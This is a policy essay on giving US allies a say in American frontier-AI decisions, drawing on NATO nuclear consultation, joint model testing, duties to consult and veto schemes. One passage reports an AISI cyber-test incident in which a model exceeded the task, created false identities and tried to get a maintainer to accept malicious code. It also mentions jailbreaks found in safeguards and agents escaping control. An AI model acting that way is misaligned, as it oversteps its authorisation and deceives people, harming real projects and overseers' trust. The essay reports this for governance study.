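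Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He calls this an experiment, and he recommends that the law require all frontier developers to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days.

Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race, as quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model puts this slightly too low. The delay holds up one pretraining run while the company's other research continues.

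The waiting period does more, provided that developers keep to it for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland gives the two earlier milestones:

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
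| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The gains are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

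Eighty-four days may well be too little time to prevent disaster, but consultation needs less. Allies who want to be heard need a known interval between the end of training and the start of use, and two weeks would be long enough for a prepared committee to discuss one model. Anthropic's 14-day promise does not quite give them that interval. It covers only research on capabilities, so the company could put the same model to other uses on the first day, and the promise does not require the company to tell any government when the 14 days begin.

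Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a delay is real. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc slowdowns. Allies would also need delays to be predictable and verifiable, because ministers cannot schedule a discussion around a delay they learn about after it has begun.

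### Rivals and the time they gain

The usual objection to such delays is that competitors will keep working. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay shortened a six-month lead by the full six weeks, it would use up almost a quarter of it. On the same assumption, a 14-day consultation would use up about 8 per cent, and six of them in a year would use up nearly half.

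But that assumes all work stops during the delay, and Lifland's estimate suggests that hardly any of it does. The two complaints about Anthropic's announcement therefore conflict. If a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it may be a weak safety measure, but it also gives China little advantage. A short consultation held alongside testing and other research should set the company back even less, apart from any lost sales.

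Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Amodei relies more on export controls and other ways of holding China back, and thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this point.

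Either way, the objection is much stronger against an open-ended right to delay than against a fixed two-week period. Allies would do well to ask for the fixed period while the American lead lasts. If a Chinese developer caught up, each day of delay would matter to officials in Washington, much as NATO's commanders expected each hour to matter, and the officials would probably return to the old condition that allies are consulted only if time permits.

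## Advance guidelines, shared information and joint testing

NATO's condition that allies would be consulted only "if time permits" applied to the last hours before a decision. Members drafted guidelines, exchanged information and rehearsed long before then, and each of these practices could plausibly be adapted to AI. AI also allows joint testing, which non-nuclear allies never had with warheads because American law kept the designs from them.

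The nuclear comparison assumes that a government makes an identifiable decision about an object in custody, acts for reasons of security rather than trade, and has time to consult. Advance work, such as agreeing on guidelines, sharing information and testing jointly, can be done without some of these conditions.

### Guidelines for standing use

According to NATO, US defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed a special committee of ministers in May 1965 to study how allies could take more part in nuclear policy. The committee led to the Nuclear Planning Group, whose members could debate the wording of a rule in peacetime instead of having to argue about a strike during a war.

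An AI text might contain rules like these, in which the numbers are only examples:

- No signatory lets an AI agent damage or alter the systems of another signatory's hospitals, power grid or government.
- Before general release of a model that is far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, defenders in every signatory country get access to the model or to the flaws it has found.
- Signatories get 14 days' notice of such a release, and 72 hours' notice before anyone withdraws their access, except in emergencies that the text defines.
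- Agents may map a network by themselves, but a named officer approves the first entry into each new network and any step that destroys data.

Suppose a US agency wants to disable servers from which a hostile state is attacking American water companies. The servers are in that state, but the best route to them runs through a data centre in the Netherlands and a telephone company's network in Germany. The agency plans to use 50 agents, all running a frontier model, for three days. If each agent took one step per second, together they would take about 13 million steps.

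No government could consult anyone about 13 million steps, but the rules specify which steps are allowed, which need approval and which are forbidden. Renting a server in the Dutch data centre is allowed. Entering the German company's network needs an officer's approval, and if the operation involves entering 12 networks, the officer makes 12 such decisions in three days. On the second day, an agent finds that it could reach the target sooner by changing the settings of a router that also serves a German hospital. The rules forbid this, so the software that checks the agents' actions blocks the step, and the agent looks for another way. Germany's interests have thus affected the operation without anyone in Berlin knowing about it.

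Guidelines suit continuous and fast use because they take almost no time to apply at the moment of use and cover the last step as much as the first, so they don't require an identifiable decision or time to consult. But they leave gaps. Germany would surely want to be told about the entry into its telephone company's network, and perhaps to refuse it, and that would take binding rights.

An agent may also ignore the rules. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)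 describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

An intelligence agency would presumably also run its model without the usual safeguards. If each run independently strayed as often as in that test, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one in ten runs would stray. Better instructions could make the real figure much lower, but the agency would be unwise to rely on them alone. It would need to block forbidden addresses on the network itself.

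Guidelines depend most on the premise that a government decides. A text signed by governments can bind the US agency but not the developers, so Washington would have to put the rules on release and notice into contracts or a licensing law. It might also add them to promises the companies have already made, such as the self-regulation accord that AI companies had recently signed in Washington, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Without such steps, a developer could release its model without notice and without any signatory violating the agreement. The text would also not constrain people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

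Germany also could not easily find out whether the agency had followed the rules, because a changed router setting looks like a fault or the work of another country's hackers. Testing the enforcement software while keeping the operations secret would partly solve this. AISI already has a team that attacks the monitoring systems inside frontier AI companies to find out what those systems miss. Allied experts could do the same to an American agency's monitor on a practice network, without learning any targets. They would then know whether the monitor worked, but not whether the agency had switched it on.

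American officials could reasonably object that publishing the limits would help an enemy, who might hide servers behind a German hospital's network. The allies could keep the text secret, as NATO did when it left the details of the Athens guidelines out of its communiqué. But the companies would still have to see the parts that applied to them, and parliaments and journalists could not complain about breaches of rules they had not seen.

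### What allies would need to know

Sharing information requires less of the parties than any other mechanism, because one party only has to know something its allies do not and be willing to tell them early enough for it to be useful. The 1962 communiqué, reproduced by NATO, set up "special procedures" for all members to exchange information about the role of nuclear weapons in the alliance's defence. For AI, allies would want to know how capable the newest models are, what has gone wrong with them and what developers plan to release.

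A lot of the first kind is already public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the company judged the model able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released. But a Dutch official with no other source would have learned this only when the model came out, too late to prepare for it.

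The main things allies lack are earlier information and the details that companies leave out of public reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses its coverage of unreleased models, but the public version is redacted. A confidential channel could fill some of these gaps. Notice of a planned release would need to include only the date, the worrying test results and the intended safeguards, not the developer's trade secrets.

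Information about incidents has improved. AISI publicly described its July tests on 4 August, a week after they ended, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of what had happened. A new White House task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Butcher notes that Britain was preparing stricter requirements for critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related breaches. Each government will probably have reports that the other wants, which is a good basis for an exchange. But a week is too slow if an agent is still loose on the internet, so allies would also need a duty officer they could telephone.

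Secrecy will limit how widely countries share information. The American test of models' hacking abilities is classified, and the United States is unlikely to share the results with all 31 other members of NATO. According to NATO, seven countries attended the first meeting of its Nuclear Planning Group, in April 1967, and membership rotated. An AI group could also start small, though this would cause some resentment among the countries left out.

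The more basic weakness of briefings is that whoever gives them chooses what to include, and an ally cannot see what was left out. An ally that also tests the model itself can check the briefing against the results.

### Britain's early access to American models

Britain set up AISI in November 2023. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and before the end of the year the two had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of release.

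This access later deepened. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This should let testers look directly for a safeguard's weak points, which an ordinary customer would have to guess. According to AISI, tests of the two companies' protections against biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

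Other allies could, in principle, benefit too. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists national security partners and international counterparts among those told of the findings. eWeek reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

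Joint testing depends on only some of the five premises. The developer must have custody of the model, plan to release it, and have a few weeks for testing before the release, which is usually the case. No government has to make the decision. But the developer has to be willing, since AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and in September it became clear that Washington had to be willing too.

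Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of that month to American organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. AISI did test OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week.

On 24 September Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added, "Because they're American companies," and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

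Anthropic declined to comment, but it appears to have complied, since it had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Its announcement had promised only to work with the US government on giving international partners access as quickly as possible. OpenAI also declined to comment. AISI's tests of Astra are hard to reconcile with a policy covering every model, unless the American agencies had finished with Astra first.

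The security reason has some merit. A model with its safeguards off could find flaws in American government software, so it is better for fewer people to have it until those flaws are fixed. AISI's own tests in July had got out of control, and on 1 October it published an account of how it was making its test environment more secure. But none of this required a halt of unknown length, since Washington could have told London how long the American tests would take.

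On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, after what Butcher describes as behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. According to Rozen, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about it. Later evidence supports the report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote in November that access had returned after 17 days. The safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, published that month, has a section on testing by AISI, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

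The 17 days run from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since about 1 September, so the actual gap was closer to 40 days. During that time Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, was on general release. AISI could presumably have tested it as a customer, but only with the safeguards on. Testers turn the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a universal jailbreak.

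### A voice or a favour

Companies gave AISI early access mostly as a favour. An American office could stop it by asking the companies to withhold it, and the access resumed after a minister lobbied for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and they want it to do more work that does not depend on this access.

Yet the favour gave Britain real influence over safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's work with developers helped fix vulnerabilities before models were widely used, which is more than many formal rights to be heard achieve. The company and, increasingly, the US government still decided whether and when to release a model.

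Britain could try to make the favour a legal right, and Narayan has declined to rule out legislation. A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain might have covered Fable 5.1, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to any British organisation.

A promise from Washington to give allied testers access would do more. If US agencies had a model to themselves for the first 14 days of a full 30-day review, allied testers could have it for the remaining 16. The Americans would get a two-week start on repairing their own systems, which the unnamed official said they wanted, and the company would lose no extra time. The promise should also require notice and reasons before anyone suspends allied access. A president could still break the promise, but would have to do so openly.

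Other allies would then want the same. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If each tested a model for a week in turn, they would need ten weeks. They could instead divide the work, with one institute testing for cyber risks and another for biological ones, and share the results. Several already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, so their tests would at least be comparable. AISI has published results from an international joint test of AI agents in 2025 and signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings.

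The companies have shown interest in such an arrangement. At the G7 lunch in June, Sam Altman called for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analyses of capabilities and risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The leaders made no binding commitments. Such a forum could make national tests more consistent, but it would not give anyone early access to a model if Washington objected.

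### Rehearsing a consultation

NATO still practises nuclear consultation. Its High Level Group "exercised the consultative process" in Brussels on 25 February 2026, according to an announcement that does not describe the scenario (NATO, 2026).

An AI exercise could start from the June suspension. At 4 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, the players learn that criminals have bypassed a model's safeguards and are using the model to attack power companies. They have 90 minutes to decide whether to cut off foreign users. It is 10 p.m. in Berlin, where the German players have to find an official who can take the call and has clearance to hear the evidence, and work out what their hospitals would use instead of the model. An hour into the exercise, an AI agent from an unrelated American operation is discovered in a Danish port's computers, and Danish officials ask who can switch it off.

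The organisers would record how long each step took and whether any ally's view arrived before the decision. These records would show whether there was time to consult, so the exercise would not have to assume it. If views arrived too late several times in a row, the allies would know that they had to settle more in advance.

Company staff would have to take part in joint exercises, since they operate the controls. Some ministers should also take part in person, though ministers mostly sent stand-ins to NATO's Cold War exercises. Those who cannot spare a week might have time for a 90-minute exercise. Small exercises several times a year would probably be more useful than a single large one, because the models, the procedures and the people on duty all change.

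### Whether any of this changes decisions

Sceptics think bodies like these keep allies informed without changing decisions. NATO credits the Nuclear Planning Group with giving voice to all the allies' interests in "influencing the nuclear policy of the Alliance", but NATO is judging its own committee. Washington kept the final decision throughout, and a minister who attended the briefings may find it harder to complain afterwards. The sceptics' best evidence is Britain's experience with AI. Britain probably had closer technical ties to the American developers than any other ally, yet it apparently got no warning in June, and Washington interrupted those ties in September.

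Allies have more influence on rules and safeguards than on individual decisions. West Germany helped draft guidelines for the first use of nuclear weapons and won the principle of special weight, though the principle was vague. NATO also gives its Nuclear Planning Group much of the credit for reducing the types of nuclear system deployed in Europe from eleven in 1971 to one by 2017, though the end of the Cold War must explain most of that reduction.

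The testing record is more persuasive, because AISI told developers about specific weaknesses that they could repair. AISI may also have helped Narayan in October. AISI was useful to the Americans, whose testing centre had worked with it on Kimi K3 in July. But the White House has not explained why it changed its position.

On this evidence, the sceptic is largely right about decisions that Washington makes alone and in a hurry, but wrong about the safeguards. This is a better result for AI than for nuclear weapons, because rules and safeguards govern most uses of a model. Allies could check whether they have any influence by recording each objection they raise and what Washington or the developer changed in response. If the record showed no changes after two years, they would have good reason to stop attending briefings and press for binding rights.

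## Duties to consult, joint decisions and vetoes

Guidelines and joint tests influence how people use AI in general, but allies may also want rights over particular decisions, such as whether to release a model or carry out a cyber operation. The weakest such right is to be told about the decision beforehand, and the strongest is control over a lock that keeps a model from running until the ally agrees. Stronger rights tend to need more of the five premises to hold, so they are less likely to work for AI.

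### Notice

A duty of notice only requires the deciding party to tell its allies what it is about to do. The duty needs an identifiable event to report, which an agreed trigger can supply. It hardly depends on the other premises, because a company can give notice of its own decisions, the information is still useful if other copies of the system exist, and sending a message takes little time.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project report sudden dangerous abilities through something like CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. In the system's first year, delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal is for American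 officials only, but adding duty officers in allied capitals would be technically simple.

Notice is of little use if it comes too late. Michaels notes in *No Annihilation Without Representation* that in some Cold War crises, "consultation" meant telling NATO members about a decision already taken. An agreement on AI should therefore set a minimum period between notice and action. If the US government had warned allied governments just a few hours before the June suspension, British hospitals could have prepared to switch models, even if the US had dismissed the UK's objections.

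Prior consultation is harder for secret operations. If the United States tells Germany that its agents will enter a German network tonight, the target may find out. Notice might have to come a day or two afterwards, when Germany could still check for damage and complain but could no longer prevent the operation.

### A duty to consult

Under a duty to consult, the deciding party must also ask for its allies' views and wait a set time for them. In NATO's history the firmest duties of this kind were between two leaders. In 1971 Britain agreed that its prime minister would "consult directly with" the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, though the chancellor did not have to agree. The duty applied even when there was no time to consult within NATO. France deployed short-range nuclear missiles in 1974 that would probably have hit targets in West Germany,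 but President Mitterrand did not promise to consult Bonn about such strikes until 1986, and the two countries had still not settled how to do so when the Cold War ended.

For AI, a telephone call between named officials would suit an urgent operation that runs through an ally's network, and the 14-day discussion during the government's review would suit a release. Both require an identifiable decision, some time, and a decision-maker that has promised to consult. Washington can make that promise for its own decisions, but a contract or law would be needed to cover the companies' decisions. Copying matters little, because nobody has to follow the allies' advice. Commercial rivalry matters less than it would with a veto, because Washington can refuse a French request for delay if it suspects the request is meant to help Mistral.

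The agreement also has to specify when the duty to consult begins. In 1969 American officials held that they did not have to consult NATO even about a commander's formal request for nuclear weapons until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it. Allies who objected would then have had to persuade the United States to change its mind. The equivalent for an AI model would be asking allies for their views after the developer had announced a launch date, so the duty should begin when testing begins.

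### The emergency exception

Any duty to consult needs an exception for emergencies, and a loosely worded one would cover almost everything. The Athens guidelines called for consultation if time and circumstances permitted, which left the judgement to the country that wanted to act. If an AI agreement used a similar phrase, officials could call any release urgent because a competitor was about to release a system too.

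The events of 2026 suggest that a duty to consult with a narrow exception for emergencies would still apply to most decisions. At least four American decisions that year affected allies' access to models: the suspension of 12 June, the letter of 26 June that restored access only to American organisations, the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, and the request that developers keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished. Only the first had a good claim to be an emergency. The others concerned planned releases or access that Washington had already cut off.

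The parties could follow Canada's example and list the emergencies: attackers are using the model, thieves are copying its weights, or an agent has escaped its operator's control. The response to each is to stop a model, so the exception could be limited to shutdowns and withdrawals of access. That limit would sometimes be too strict, because defenders facing a large attack might need a new model before consultation had finished.

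Emergency measures could also expire if allies were not consulted within a set time. With a seven-day limit, the June suspension would have ended on 19 June unless Washington had consulted them by then. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also provides for urgent decisions. A technical body makes them quickly, and any member of the council above it, initially the United States and China, can veto them.

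Allies can also give their views before an emergency begins. In 1951 American officials proposed "informal and exploratory" talks with Canada about world situations that might lead to nuclear use, so that each country would know the other's opinion in advance. An AI equivalent could be a short file of each ally's views. An official with 90 minutes to act might not reach anyone in London, but could read in a minute that Britain wanted its hospitals exempted from any cutoff.

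### Who would have special weight

Under NATO's principle of special weight, the views of the allies most directly involved count for more. Applying it to AI means identifying the most exposed allies, who differ from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Most exposed allies | Could Washington identify them in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber operation | States whose networks the agents enter or damage | Only in part, because agents choose their route as they go |
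| A large training run | The state hosting the data centre | Yes |
| A public release | Nearly all of them | There is no smaller group to identify |
| Withdrawal of access | States whose services rely on the model | Mostly, from the developer's customer records |

States whose networks are affected have the strongest claim to a say in the decision, since their position is much like West Germany's was. A data-centre host has a good claim while a training run stays at one site for months, particularly if a rival might sabotage the site. Its claim is weak once the model is in service, because the developer can answer the same request from a data centre in Norway or Virginia.

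Suppliers of chip-making equipment have the weakest claim to special weight. Dutch machines may have helped make the chips behind every frontier model, so counting suppliers would give the Netherlands special weight in every decision, even though it is no more exposed than Denmark. Suppliers' bargaining power is a reason for Washington to make a deal with them, but special weight was meant for allies who would suffer the consequences.

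NATO never defined how much extra the views given special weight should count. For AI, the principle would be most useful for deciding which allies to call first. If each call takes ten minutes and one official makes them all, calling 31 allies takes more than five hours, but the same official could reach nine of them in 90 minutes. The principle still applies in this limited way, at least where the most exposed allies can be identified.

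### Joint decisions

A joint decision depends on nearly all the premises. There must be a decision to agree on, a government able to make the developer wait, and enough time to reach agreement. A refusal must also be effective, which it is only while nobody can get the same capability elsewhere. Commercial motives also become a more serious problem, because an ally could refuse in order to hold back a competitor's product.

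Belfield considers several voting systems for a joint American and allied AI project, including consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects Washington to keep the decision and only notify or consult its partners, as with the F-35 fighter, which allies helped develop but which benefits the United States most. The partners could still object and, if Washington ignored them, leave and withdraw their funding.

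The philosopher William MacAskill made a more ambitious proposal in January 2026, in the note for Forethought where he also suggested splitting the key to a model's weights. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence closely. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

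The members would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, in training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. They would ban frontier training outside the project, so that nobody had to race and no single country ended up controlling superintelligence. The draft treaty requires approval for outside training runs above 10^27 operations, though the project could change this limit. The limit would have to start much lower, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of that.

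Votes are allocated according to shares in the project. The United States gets 52 per cent and the other eight founders split 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, can make them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the values it is trained to follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders can therefore block a deployment. The United States can block one alone, since the other members have only 48 per cent of the votes, but it needs the agreement of at least five other founders to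 deploy a model.

Even those five might not be enough. If the eight allies have equal shares, each holds just under 1.9 per cent. The United States and five allies then have 61.4 per cent of the votes, and need another 5.3 points from the remaining founders or from later members. The result also depends on whether shares without a vote count towards the total, which MacAskill does not specify:

| Shares that count towards the total | US share of the total | Other votes needed for two-thirds |
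|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52 per cent | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale, if companies buy all of it | 67.5 per cent | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6 per cent | None |

If only the founders can vote but all shares count towards the total, each ally with an equal share has a veto, because the nine founders together have 67 per cent, barely over two-thirds. If shares without a vote don't count, the United States has more than two-thirds by itself, and only the separate rule about founders restrains it. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that draft, the United States might be able to deploy a model against the wishes of every other member.

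Two other details weaken the allies' position. Enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so the United States could block any action against its own breaches. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so the rule might not cover internal use.

The original Intelsat is some evidence that the United States might accept such limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners for 14 kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, and from 1973 the American share was capped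 at 40 per cent. But communications satellites mattered much less to the armed forces than AGI would, and American firms were not already selling satellite services to hundreds of millions of people, as they now sell AI.

MacAskill calls the proposal work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and only tentatively considers it feasible and desirable. In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment.

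### Knorr's scheme for a NATO missile force

MacAskill's American veto prevents other countries from overruling the United States, a problem that helped make an earlier scheme unacceptable. In February 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed a way to control a NATO force of medium-range nuclear missiles. All 15 members would decide by consensus in peacetime, but in war, when there was less time, a group of five would decide by majority vote. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have ordered a nuclear strike over the objections of the United States and Britain, which Michaels calls scarcely credible.

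Knorr's three countries would have had positive control, whereas MacAskill's allies could only prevent a deployment. But Knorr's idea of a smaller group for emergencies is worth borrowing if the group can only stop deployments. For instance, three of five duty officers might be able to suspend a new model for 48 hours. They could act at night or over a weekend, when a vote of all nine governments would come too late.

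### Switches and locks

Besides voting rules, MacAskill proposes splitting the project's computing capacity equally between the United States and other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States seized them after building AGI. He does not specify whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop by itself what the voting rules let only four founders block, even after losing a vote.

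MacAskill concedes in a footnote, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." He prefers Lukas Finnveden's variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, because he thinks the US would find it more acceptable. Lauris Norstad, who had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe, made a similar suggestion for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. A small group would decide by majority, but a dissenting member could withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO.

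Destroying chips would work more as a costly protest than as a veto. If the eight allies owned equal parts of half the capacity, one of them could lengthen the project's work by about 7 per cent by destroying its chips, and all eight together could double the time. The allies would also lose their investment, while the United States would still have its half and possibly a copy of the weights. The split key in MacAskill's plan is meant to prevent the United States from having such a copy, but it protects the weights only until someone decrypts them and keeps a copy.

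*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a different lock, built into AI chips, which would enforce rules that only a group of approvers could change. If every approver has to agree, any one of them can veto the whole industry's operations. The paper suggests that this might be desirable for research and development, because the consequences would be global. Chips that serve existing users could run under permanent basic rules, which would let service continue during a dispute but prevent anyone from using those chips to develop stronger models. The paper also predicts that major states will reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

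A hardware veto depends above all on custody of the chips, which allies mostly lack for now because most AI compute is under American control. New locks also would not affect chips built without them. An ally might still obtain a lock on a data centre on its own soil, but it can already cut the power there.

### Stopping a release and weakening a threat

Washington's main argument against nuclear vetoes was that they made its threats less believable. Vetoes over some uses of AI raise the same problem. If the United States threatened to answer an attack with an AI-driven cyber operation that any of eight allies could veto, an adversary might reasonably expect no response.

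A right to pause the release of a risky model is different, because the release is not a threat that an adversary has to believe. Involving allies can even add credibility when the adversary needs to believe a promise of restraint, since a partner's right to refuse strengthens that promise. Belfield argues that an adversary would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because it would be hard to persuade several governments in secret to take part.

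Too many vetoes would still stop useful models. Suppose eight allies vote on a release that the United States supports. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting if the model is harmless and a 70 per cent chance if it is dangerous:

| Who can stop the release | Harmless releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ally | 57 per cent | More than 99.9 per cent |
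| Any four allies | 0.5 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Only all eight together | Almost none | 6 per cent |

On these assumptions, MacAskill's four-founder rule looks like a good compromise. Real results would be worse, because allies reading the same test reports would tend to make the same mistakes. Still, it seems clear that a single objection should not be enough for a long pause.

The length of the pause also matters, because a pause loses its purpose once a rival has an equally capable model, and by the estimates above open models tend to be a few months behind. The original Intelsat's 60-day rule suggests a way to prevent deadlock. For example, four allies might be able to pause a release for 14 days, and six might be able to extend the pause to 30 days. The developer could use the time to fix the problem, and a rival that had bribed or bullied a few governments would gain only a few weeks.

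The right should apply before a model enters service, since switching off a model that hospitals depend on can itself cause harm. It should also be tied to a checkpoint the project would have anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AGI project stop at fixed points until its staff have made a positive case that continuing is safe. Allies could be entitled to see that case and to send it back once if enough of them found it unconvincing.

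A pause therefore needs an identifiable start, a law or contract that makes the developer wait, and a lead of at least a few months. It creates time for discussion rather than requiring that time to exist already. Of the binding rights, it is the most likely to carry over from nuclear weapons to AI, but without legislation the US government cannot yet reliably promise that a company will wait.

### American objections

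American officials would still have reasons to refuse. A pause would reduce the country's lead over China, although a two-week pause alongside testing would reduce it only a little. Allies would also need detailed test results to vote sensibly, so secrets could leak from eight more governments. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with several of these allies, and that a joint project could keep its data centres in America under American guards.

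The objection about deadlock is harder to answer. The forum post *lit review of some international organisations* describes a general trade-off in which a larger required majority protects more states from being outvoted but makes decisions slower and more expensive to reach. MacAskill himself lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because it could let competitors overtake the project or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system.

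The largest obstacle is that Washington doesn't have to agree. MacAskill thinks it might agree in order to share costs, attract foreign researchers and be first in line for chips. He also lists threats that allies could make, from withholding chip-making machines to supplying China. The threat to supply China looks weak at present, since the draft American letter on Pax Silica warned 35 partner countries against joining China's rival AI framework, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica*. MacAskill expects allies to take bigger risks if they believe that superintelligence is near. That is plausible, but the same belief would make the United States less willing to give up any control.

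### The Danish worry

Some allies may not want a binding right to take part in nuclear decisions, even if Washington offers one. In the 1950s, the Danish government faced public pressure to refuse, and some in the government also worried about the responsibility that taking part would bring.

With AI, ministers could be blamed whichever way they voted. If Denmark approved a model and criminals used it to shut down a port, the opposition would ask why the government had not stopped it. If Denmark helped to pause the model and attackers exploited a flaw the model would have found, the opposition would ask why the government had not allowed it. A minister whom Washington had only consulted could say that the decision was American.

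That excuse is more persuasive at home than abroad. Like the nuclear hosts that Majnemer discusses, a state whose data centre was used in a cyberattack could face retaliation even if it had opposed the attack. It would bear much of the risk without having had a vote, so the extra responsibility that comes with a vote is probably worth accepting. An ally with no data centres and little involvement in operations might reasonably settle for notice.

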